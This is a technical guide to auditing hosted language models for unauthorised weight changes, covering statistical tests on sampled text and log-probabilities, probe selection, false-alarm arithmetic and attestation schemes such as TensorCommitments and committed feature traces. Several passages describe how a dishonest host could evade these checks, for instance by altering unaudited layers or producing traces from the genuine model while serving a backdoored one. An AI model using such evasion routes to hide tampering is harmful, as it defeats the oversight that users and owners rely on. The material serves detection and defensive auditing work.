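Steady differences between servers do not average out, so a test for exact equality will flag a server with unmodified weights if the sample is large enough. The threshold should therefore allow for both sampling error and the measured differences between accepted set-ups.

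### Comparing sampled text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers without using any probabilities. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on how similar the answers to the same prompt are:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the deployed model's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

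Suppose each answer is a single token, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference answers A and B equally often, while the deployed model answers A 70% of the time and B 30%. The average similarity is 0.50 within the reference answers, 0.58 within the deployed model's and 0.50 between the two sets, so MMD is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. This version of MMD equals the squared distance between the two sets of frequencies, which here is 0.2² + 0.2². *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to the tools that a model calls.

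Longer answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They then repeatedly draw two sets of answers from the reference model. The p-value is the share of these draws in which the MMD is at least as large as the observed one. If the checker can't draw more reference answers, shuffling the existing answers between the two sets gives a similar estimate.

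Their prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia excerpts. With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantised and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words.) When Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half of the time after only 42 training steps, even when the examples were computer code, which is unlike the test prompts. The researchers did not test localised edits in these experiments.

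Gao and colleagues also audited 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models, spending less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 31 unmodified endpoints would produce one or two alarms on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 11.

The relay test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* uses simpler answers. It sends five prompts that each ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. It collects 50 answers to each and compares them with 1,000 stored reference answers, using Pearson's statistic. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models the researchers priced.

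For those four models, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. This average covers 15 replacement models and only one genuine model, so it is weak evidence about the false alarm rate. Even if the test flagged the genuine model 8% of the time, the average could still be 99.5%.

The detection experiments tested only full replacement of the model. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers and is run 50 times. To be detected 95% of the time from that prompt alone, a modification must shift the probability of each answer by about 25 percentage points. Few small weight changes would do this at ordinary sampling temperatures.

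*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of whole texts, such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. It applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each feature, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For word count, this might be the difference in the share of texts with fewer than 150 words. A gap of about 12 percentage points is significant at the 5% level with 250 texts in each sample, but 1.3 points is enough with 22,000.

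The sensitivity test used mixtures of texts from two OpenAI models. With 22,000 texts in each sample, word count always distinguished mixtures whose shares differed by three percentage points, but never those that differed by one point. Samples of this size contained 2.4 million tokens from one model and 6.2 million from the other. The experiments covered replaced models, mixtures and altered system prompts, but not small weight changes.

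### Using the reference model's probabilities

In the rank-based uniformity test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the checker sends each prompt to the API only once and draws 100 answers to it from a local copy of the reference model. The checker then scores every answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The most likely token under the reference model has rank 1 and contributes 0, while the tenth most likely contributes 2.3.

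The checker then calculates the share of reference answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random. If the two models are the same, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the shares from n prompts depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ )²

Here rᵢ is the i-th smallest share. The prompts can be ordinary user questions and none needs repeating, so a provider would struggle to recognise the audit.

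Zhu and colleagues varied the share of queries answered by the altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. A test no better than chance would average about 0.05, the intended false-alarm rate.

| Modification | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
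| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Neither the rank-based test nor MMD reliably detected 8-bit quantisation. The researchers also trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on 500 harmless or harmful examples. The rank-based test detected a change during the first pass through the data, about 16 training steps, and did better than MMD in every configuration.

When the same weights were run on a different GPU, the rank-based test raised false alarms in 5.8% to 9.4% of checks and MMD in 8.4% to 14.2%, against an intended rate of 5%. With 500 trials per model, chance can't explain the highest figures. The change of GPU is one possible cause. An owner should therefore measure the false-alarm rate instead of relying on the intended one.

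Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking doesn't require access to the model's weights, but the service must return log-probabilities. The checker repeatedly requests one output token, averages the log-probability of each token listed in the responses, and compares these averages with earlier ones. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier tests.

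If a log-probability varies between queries with standard deviation s and a modification shifts it by δ, the checker needs about 48(s/δ)² queries before the change and the same number after it for 1% false alarms and 99% detection. For a shift of 0.028, that is about 6 queries in each set if s is 0.01 and 48 if s is 0.028. This assumes that the noise is independent from one query to the next, which is not true if the service moves to different hardware between the two sets of queries.

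| Test | What the checker needs | Output per check | Small weight changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from both models | 250 answers of up to 50 tokens | Full fine-tuning, quantisation |
| Relay test | Text from both models | 250 short answers | None |
| Linguistic features | Text from both models | 11,000 or 22,000 texts | None |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Reference weights | 100 answers of up to 30 tokens | LoRA, quantisation |
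| Token margins in DiFR | Reference weights; seed or temperature zero | 300 to 10,000 tokens | Quantisation |
| Log-probability tracking | Earlier log-probabilities | One token per query | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, noise, pruning |

### Combining many probes

If a checker tests 100 probes separately at a 1% false-alarm rate, an intact model has a 63% chance of failing at least one, assuming the probes are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the intended overall rate by the number of tests, so the checker would test each probe at 0.01%. Equivalently, the checker can multiply the smallest p-value by 100 and compare the result with 1%.

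Dima and colleagues use this correction and also try Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values. The relay test instead uses the Cauchy combination, which converts each p-value p into tan(π(0.5 − p)), averages the results and converts the average back into a p-value. The best method depends on how many probes react, as the combined p-values for two sets of five probes show.

| p-values from five probes | Bonferroni | Cauchy | Fisher |
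|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.0001, four at 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| All five at 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |

The Bonferroni and Cauchy methods suit a localised edit that affects only one probe. Fisher's method suits noise in all the weights, which slightly changes the result of every probe, but it requires independent tests. Probes sent to the same server share its hardware and load, so their results can be dependent, and Fisher's method can then give a p-value that is too small. The Cauchy method is less affected by this dependence.

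The relay test assigns a probe a p-value of 1 when both endpoints always give the same answer to it. The Cauchy formula turns this into an extremely large negative number, which would cancel any evidence from the other probes. A checker who uses the formula should leave such a probe out of the average.

### How many alarms are real

A daily check with a 1% false-alarm rate raises between three and four false alarms a year. An owner who monitors 100 endpoints this way can expect one a day.

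Suppose one in 1,000 checks is run on a modified model, and the test has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 checks, 100 are run on modified models, and 95 of those raise an alarm. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of all alarms are real. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 10, and about 90% of alarms would be real.

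Raising the threshold also makes real modifications harder to detect. If the statistic follows a normal distribution, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% with the same number of answers lowers the detection rate from 95% to about 60%. Keeping the detection rate at 95% takes about 1.8 times as many answers.

Repeating only the checks that raise an alarm takes less work. Two independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, have a combined rate of 0.01%, and they both detect a modification 90% of the time. The second check adds only about 1% to the total work. However, it removes only alarms caused by chance. If the host has moved the model to another type of GPU, the second check will probably raise an alarm too.

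### Testing while answers arrive

A checker can save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, but testing repeatedly at the usual threshold makes an intact model more likely to fail. RESF handles this by dividing its error rate among up to 71 tests. Wald's sequential test instead keeps a running total of the evidence.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and the checker wants to detect a model that gives the first answer 90% of the time. Each first answer adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to a running total, and each second answer adds ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The checker raises an alarm if the total reaches 9.2 and accepts the model if it falls to −3.0. These limits give a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% and a detection rate of about 95%. On average, the test needs roughly 7 answers for an intact model and roughly 24 for the modified one, whereas a test with a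 fixed sample size needs about 35 every time.

A checker who doesn't know what the modification does can estimate the alternative probabilities from the answers so far and use them to score the next answer. If the total starts at zero and never resets, an intact model's total has at most a 0.01% chance of ever reaching ln(10,000), or 9.2, however long the checks continue. This guarantee requires accurate reference probabilities. The reference must also allow for the measured noise floor, because a small, steady difference caused by new hardware will add up and eventually raise an alarm.

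### Ruling out other causes

After a repeated alarm, the checker should start with the causes that are easiest to test, beginning with temperature and other sampling settings. Repeating the probes at temperature zero removes the effect of these settings, but it can hide a small weight change unless the leading tokens are nearly tied. Log-probabilities calculated at temperature 1 avoid this problem.

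The system prompt comes next, because it can affect the answers more than a weight change does. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, hidden prompts that encouraged harmful answers scored between 0.86 and 0.90 with the rank-based test, compared with at most 0.64 for 4-bit quantisation. Harmless instructions can also raise an alarm. The relay test flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of checks after the researchers added style or format instructions, such as to answer in lower case.

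The direction of a difference does not reliably indicate its cause. When Dima and colleagues told Llama 3 70B to ignore a statement that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", the average sentiment of its book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42. The average also fell, to 0.48, when they told it to ignore a statement that it was the brightest and happiest.

Many APIs report the number of input tokens. If that number has risen by the same amount for every probe, the host has probably added text to the prompt. A changed chat template can have the same effect, so the checker should run the reference model with older and newer templates and see whether either removes the difference. Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services running Llama 3.1 8B and found that three differed clearly from their reference. Two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template and system prompt,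 which probably explains much of their difference from the reference.

Formatting differences can also trigger a flag. MMD flagged one Mistral service in every trial because the service removed the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the flag rate fell to 21%.

To check for quantisation, the owner can make 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the reference and see which one the service resembles most. In Karvonen and colleagues' audit, SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit precision, and its score was close to that of their 8-bit copy. The owner should also run the reference on the host's type of GPU, if known. Quantisation changes the weights, so it is an unauthorised modification unless the owner approved it.

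The owner should check for an approved update last because this check depends on the operator's records. A recorded update is not enough to explain the alarm, since someone could have made another change at the same time. The owner should build a new reference from the approved weights and confirm that the service matches it. If no approved configuration matches, the owner has good reason to inspect the weights.

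### What text alone cannot separate

Some weight changes affect a model's text in exactly the same way as a harmless change of setting. For example, multiplying every entry of the final output matrix by 1.1 multiplies all the logits by 1.1, assuming the model adds no constant to them. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/1.1 (about 0.91) gives the same probabilities for every prompt, so no amount of sampled text can distinguish the two changes. Log-probabilities calculated at a temperature of 1 can distinguish them, because only the weight change alters those values.

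A model's answers can't show whether an instruction is in a hidden prompt or in the weights. An operator could fine-tune a model to answer as if a particular system prompt were present. If the imitation were exact, the fine-tuned model's answers would match those of the original model with that prompt. The relay test similarly cannot distinguish a replaced model from an added search tool or another change to the service.

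Mixed routing, where the host sends some queries to a different model, can also be hard to tell from a modification. Suppose the reference model answers A or B equally often on a prompt. If the host sends 10% of queries to a model that always answers A, it will return A 55% of the time. A slight modification to the reference model could produce the same rate. Other prompts may distinguish the two explanations, but only if the checker knows how the possible replacement models answer them.

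The relay test estimates the share of rerouted queries by comparing the answers with a list of candidate models. In simulations with an equal mixture and 50 answers per prompt, the typical error was about six percentage points. But the method assumes that the true replacement is on the list. If the cause is an adapter, the test may still return the best-fitting candidate.

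## Choosing a mix of probes and testing it

An owner with the reference weights can test candidate probes in advance on copies of the model altered in known ways, then keep a set that detects even the subtlest changes. A customer without the weights can practise the method on a similar open model, but has to find new border inputs for the real service.

### Making modified copies

The copies should include every kind of change that worries the owner, each at several strengths, because a test that detects large changes can miss small ones. Chauvin and colleagues pruned between 1/1,024 and all of the weights in five models. Their log-probability tracking had an AUC of at least 0.9 even when only 1/1,024 of the weights were missing. A 100-question algebra test reached that AUC only when at least 1/16 were missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were missing.

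The weakest changes tested should be too small for the probes to detect. Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on changes as small as pruning about one weight in a million and adding noise with a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁹.

The owner should set some copies aside before choosing any probes. One possible division is:

| Kind of change | Copies for choosing probes | Copies withheld for the final test |
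|---|---|---|
| Trained adapters | Ranks 4 and 16, trained on code and customer service | Ranks 8 and 64, trained on medical questions and on a backdoor |
| Gaussian noise | All weights, at six levels | One layer at a time, at six levels |
| Localised edits | Attention and MLP matrices in early, middle and late layers | Embedding rows, normalisation gains and ROME edits |

The withheld copies contain kinds of change that were not used to choose the probes. The final test therefore estimates how well the probes would detect a modification the owner did not plan for.

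The number of training steps is a poor measure of an adapter's strength. After one step on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, full fine-tuning had changed the weights about 3,000 times as much as LoRA, and after 256 steps about 250 times as much. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this gap to LoRA's low rank, but rank can explain only a small part of it. The model's largest attention matrices are 896 by 896, and the best rank-8 approximation of such a matrix keeps at least 9% of its Frobenius norm, so limiting the rank to 8 reduces the change at most 11-fold. The very low learning rate they used for both kinds of training (10⁻⁶), combined with LoRA's matrix B starting at zero, probably matters more than rank. An owner should train adapters at the learning rates normally used for them and record the Frobenius norm of each change.

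Rounding can also erase a small modification. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. Before counting a missed copy as a failure, the owner should confirm that its stored weights differ from the reference.

### Measuring and selecting the probes

The owner runs each candidate probe on every copy made for choosing probes, and on the unmodified model under each accepted server set-up. Even replacing the whole model can leave many responses unchanged. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) found that two models, one 4.5 times the size of the other, gave byte-identical replies to 37.5% of the probes.

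The test server should be as busy as the deployed one, because other users' queries affect rounding. Chauvin and colleagues simulated this traffic by mixing 16 test prompts with 48 unrelated prompts before each run. They collected 10,000 outputs per prompt from every model and variant.

The results form a table of detection rates, with one row per probe and one column per modified copy. To choose a set, the owner can start with the probe that has the highest average rate, then repeatedly find the copy that the current set detects least often and add the probe that most improves detection of that copy. ESF selects probes by distance, which requires no modified copies but can't show which changes the set still misses.

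Choosing the probes with the highest measured detection rates favours those that did well by luck. Suppose 500 candidate probes each detect an edit 5% of the time and the owner tries each one 20 times. On average, about one of them will detect the edit at least five times and appear to have a detection rate of 25% or more. The owner should therefore measure the chosen probes again with fresh runs.

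### An invented example of a mixed set

Suppose ten token probes each detect a localised edit 5% of the time. If their misses are independent, all ten miss the edit with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the set detects it 40% of the time. If the owner replaces five of them with stress probes that each detect the edit 30% of the time, and misses are still independent, the chance that all ten miss falls to 0.95⁵ × 0.7⁵, or 13%, and detection rises to 87%.

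The stress probes may be worse than the token probes at detecting other changes. For example, each token probe might detect an adapter 50% of the time and each stress probe only 20%.

| Token probes | Stress probes | Localised edit detected | Adapter detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 87% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| 0 | 10 | 97.2% | 89.3% |

A mix of two token probes and eight stress probes gives the highest detection rate for whichever change is harder to detect. This comparison assumes that all the mixes have the same false-alarm rate. If the stress probes are noisier, they need stricter thresholds and will detect fewer changes.

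### When probes miss the same change

Misses are often not independent across probes. For example, every probe misses an edit to the embedding of a token that none of them contains. Probes can also all miss the same edit when they come from one search method and react to the same few directions of weight change.

Ten probes that each detect 5% of edits will together detect 50% of them if no two probes detect the same edit, but only 5% if they all detect the same edits. The independence formula gives 40%, which is near the top of this range.

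The mixed set can fall short in the same way. Suppose half of all localised edits are invisible to every stress probe, and each stress probe detects 60% of the other half. Each still detects 30% of edits on average, but five together detect only 49%. With five independent token probes added, the total is 61% instead of 87%. However many stress probes of the same kind were added, they could not detect more than 50% of edits on their own.

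To measure how much the probes overlap, the owner makes many different edits of one kind, runs every probe on each edited model, and counts the edits that at least one probe detects. Comparing pairs of probes shows which are redundant. If two probes each miss 70% of edits and their misses are independent, 49% of edits escape both, so adding the second probe raises detection by 21 percentage points. If 65% escape both, adding it raises detection by only 5 points. Repeating the probes on a single edited copy can't show this overlap because it measures only the randomness of the responses.

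Scores from an unmodified model can depend on each other too. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a check on a hosted model's internal features and reports a correlation of 0.88 within a session. If every pair of scores had that correlation, the average of ten scores would be about as uncertain as the average of 1.1 independent scores.

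### Testing the chosen set

After fixing the probes and thresholds, the owner runs the probes on the withheld copies and on unmodified servers that were not used to set the thresholds. The owner should report the results separately for each kind and strength of change. If the owner then adjusts the probes to improve these results, the withheld copies have influenced the choice of probes, and a fair test needs new copies.

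Testing a probe set on new modified copies of a model does not necessarily test it on new kinds of change. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their weight-based detector on unseen adapters for instruction following, reasoning, question answering, code and classification, in three model families. A probe set tested only on adapters, even varied ones, would still be untested on other kinds of change, such as localised edits.

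Small tests leave wide uncertainty about error rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, 100 clean runs would still have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. A test with no false alarms in 100 runs therefore gives an upper 95% limit of about 3%, which could mean 11 false alarms a year with daily checks. When a test produces no false alarms, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent runs. By the same arithmetic, a probe set that detects 30 out of 30 modified copies could still have a true detection rate as low as 90%.

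Liu reports no false alarms in 112 honest runs, which gives an upper limit of 2.64% on the false-alarm rate. Liu set the threshold at the highest of those 112 scores, so none of them could exceed it. The limit still holds for a threshold chosen this way, but only if the runs are independent and future servers resemble the ones tested. Liu's earlier threshold of 1.13 shows why this resemblance matters. It was the highest score in 64 runs with a single type of attention kernel. It would have raised at least one false alarm in the 48 runs Liu later added with several kernels, where the highest honest score was 1.509.

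### Common faults

- **Untrained adapters.** Adapters filled with random numbers can't stand in for trained ones.
- **One base model.** Probes and thresholds that work on one model can fail on another.
- **One random seed.** Two adapters trained on the same data can differ considerably, so the owner should train several with different seeds.
- **Selection and testing on the same changes.** The chosen probes are partly the lucky ones, and their detection rate will probably fall on new changes.
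- **Clean runs on one machine.** These leave out the differences between GPUs and between serving programs.
- **A single average.** A set that detects 95% of nine kinds of change and none of the tenth still averages 85.5%.

### Evidence that needs the provider's cooperation

Probes test only the weights that the host uses to answer them. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) found that unusually sensitive queries can be easier for a dishonest host to recognise, though it tested image classifiers, not language models. Methods built into the device or the serving software can provide stronger evidence, but someone other than the checker has to install them.

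*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for models that run on phones and similar devices. Before sale, the device vendor adjusts each layer slightly so that it produces a secret pattern of bits for certain stored inputs. While the model is in use, an isolated part of the processor checks the bits of a few randomly chosen layers after every 100 tokens. A single wrong bit blocks the model. The check adds far less overhead than running the whole model inside the isolated area, which made generation about six to seven times slower.

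When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, all four failed the check. Each round samples four layers, so the chance that ten rounds miss all the altered ones is 0.4%. Ten rounds would miss an edit to a single layer 26% of the time. Even a round that samples that layer might miss the edit, because the check reads only about 20 bits per layer and the edit might not change them. A separate system monitors the model's memory and is meant to block adapters or edits added while the model is running.

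*TensorCommitments* is designed for hosted models. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the hidden states behind an answer without revealing them. The checker picks some of the hidden-state values at random, and the provider must supply them along with a proof that they match the commitment. The checker uses the published weights to recompute the chosen values from their inputs. For Llama 2 13B, this added 99 milliseconds to a 10.2-second response, and the checker needed 12 milliseconds and no GPU. zkLLM, an earlier method that proves every operation, took 803 seconds.

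The method detected 96% of attacks in its main test. In a test of ways to cut costs, it detected 99% of attempts to skip layers, 92% of low-rank approximations of the weights and 90% of 4-bit copies. A localised edit could be much harder to find. If an edit to one row changes one of a layer's 4,096 output values, and the checker selects that layer half the time and samples 100 of its values, the chance of detecting the edit is only about 1.2% per response. Checking later layers doesn't help, because the provider computes them correctly from the altered value.

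The choice of layers also depends on what the checker wants to detect. If the checker always audits the layers with the most influence on the output, a provider that knows this can alter other layers without ever being caught, but these alterations changed the output in only 4% of attacks. With random selection, 20% of attacks escaped detection, and 11% of attacks both escaped and changed the output. Random selection is therefore better for a checker who wants to detect any weight change.

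In Liu's method, the provider commits to a feature trace before the checker chooses which positions to inspect. The trace lists the 32 strongest features at each position, which a sparse autoencoder computes from one layer's hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. The checker compares the features in the trace with ones recorded from the genuine model on 96 reference prompts.

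This check rejected all 17 simulated substitutes, including smaller models trained to imitate the genuine model's features. None of the substitutes was a lightly modified copy of the genuine model, so the result is little evidence of how well the check detects small weight changes. Editing any layer after the recorded one doesn't change the trace for a given text. A provider can also answer with an altered model and run the genuine one separately to produce the trace. Liu found that this took about as long as honest service, so a host that wants to save money has no reason to do it, but an attacker who wants to install a backdoor still does.

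| Method | What a pass shows | Who must cooperate | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttestLLM | The sampled layers carry the vendor's watermark | The device vendor; the device's operating system must also be trustworthy | 8.3–9.3% more time and 7.0–7.3% more energy per token |
| *TensorCommitments* | The sampled values follow from the published weights, within a tolerance | The provider, and whoever generates the secret set-up values honestly | 0.97% for the provider and 0.12% for the checker |
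| Committed feature traces | Features fixed before the challenge resemble the genuine model's | The provider; the model also needs a public sparse autoencoder | At most 2.1% with 32 queries at once, 18.5% with one |

### A plan for text-only access

1. As early as possible, search single-token prompts at temperature zero for border inputs. On most of the commercial services tested with B3IT, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Record 50 answers to each of at least five border inputs.
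2. Add stress probes, questions about facts that someone might want to falsify, and requests that the model should refuse. Record how often each answer occurs.
3. Every day, draw three answers to each of five border inputs and compute the average total variation distance. In the live trial, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if this average stayed above 0.5 for at least four days after at least four days below it. At the average price of the services they monitored, even hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service.
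4. Run the rest of the set every week, at irregular times and among ordinary queries. If the service doesn't allow temperature zero, an owner with the reference weights can use low-entropy probes instead of border inputs.
5. After an alarm, repeat the check and rule out other causes. Find new border inputs only after establishing that the current weights are the approved ones.

### A plan for an owner with log-probabilities

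1. Use a very short prompt, such as "x", as the main check. In the TinyChange tests, the longest of 16 prompts improved AUC by only about one percentage point over the shortest.
2. Add a second set for localised edits, including lists that cover the vocabulary and prompts that divide attention between different words. Choose it with the modified copies.
3. Run both sets on the reference model under every accepted set-up, and store the average and spread of each token's log-probability. If a token is missing from a response's list, use the lowest log-probability in that list, as Chauvin and colleagues do.
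4. Query the short prompt every hour and compare the latest 24 responses with the stored reference. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues compared each 24-hour window with the one before, which can miss a change that a host introduces gradually.
5. Run the second set every day, or after any known update or restart. If an alarm persists, compare the log-probabilities with those of the modified copies to see which kind of change fits best, and then ask to inspect the weights.
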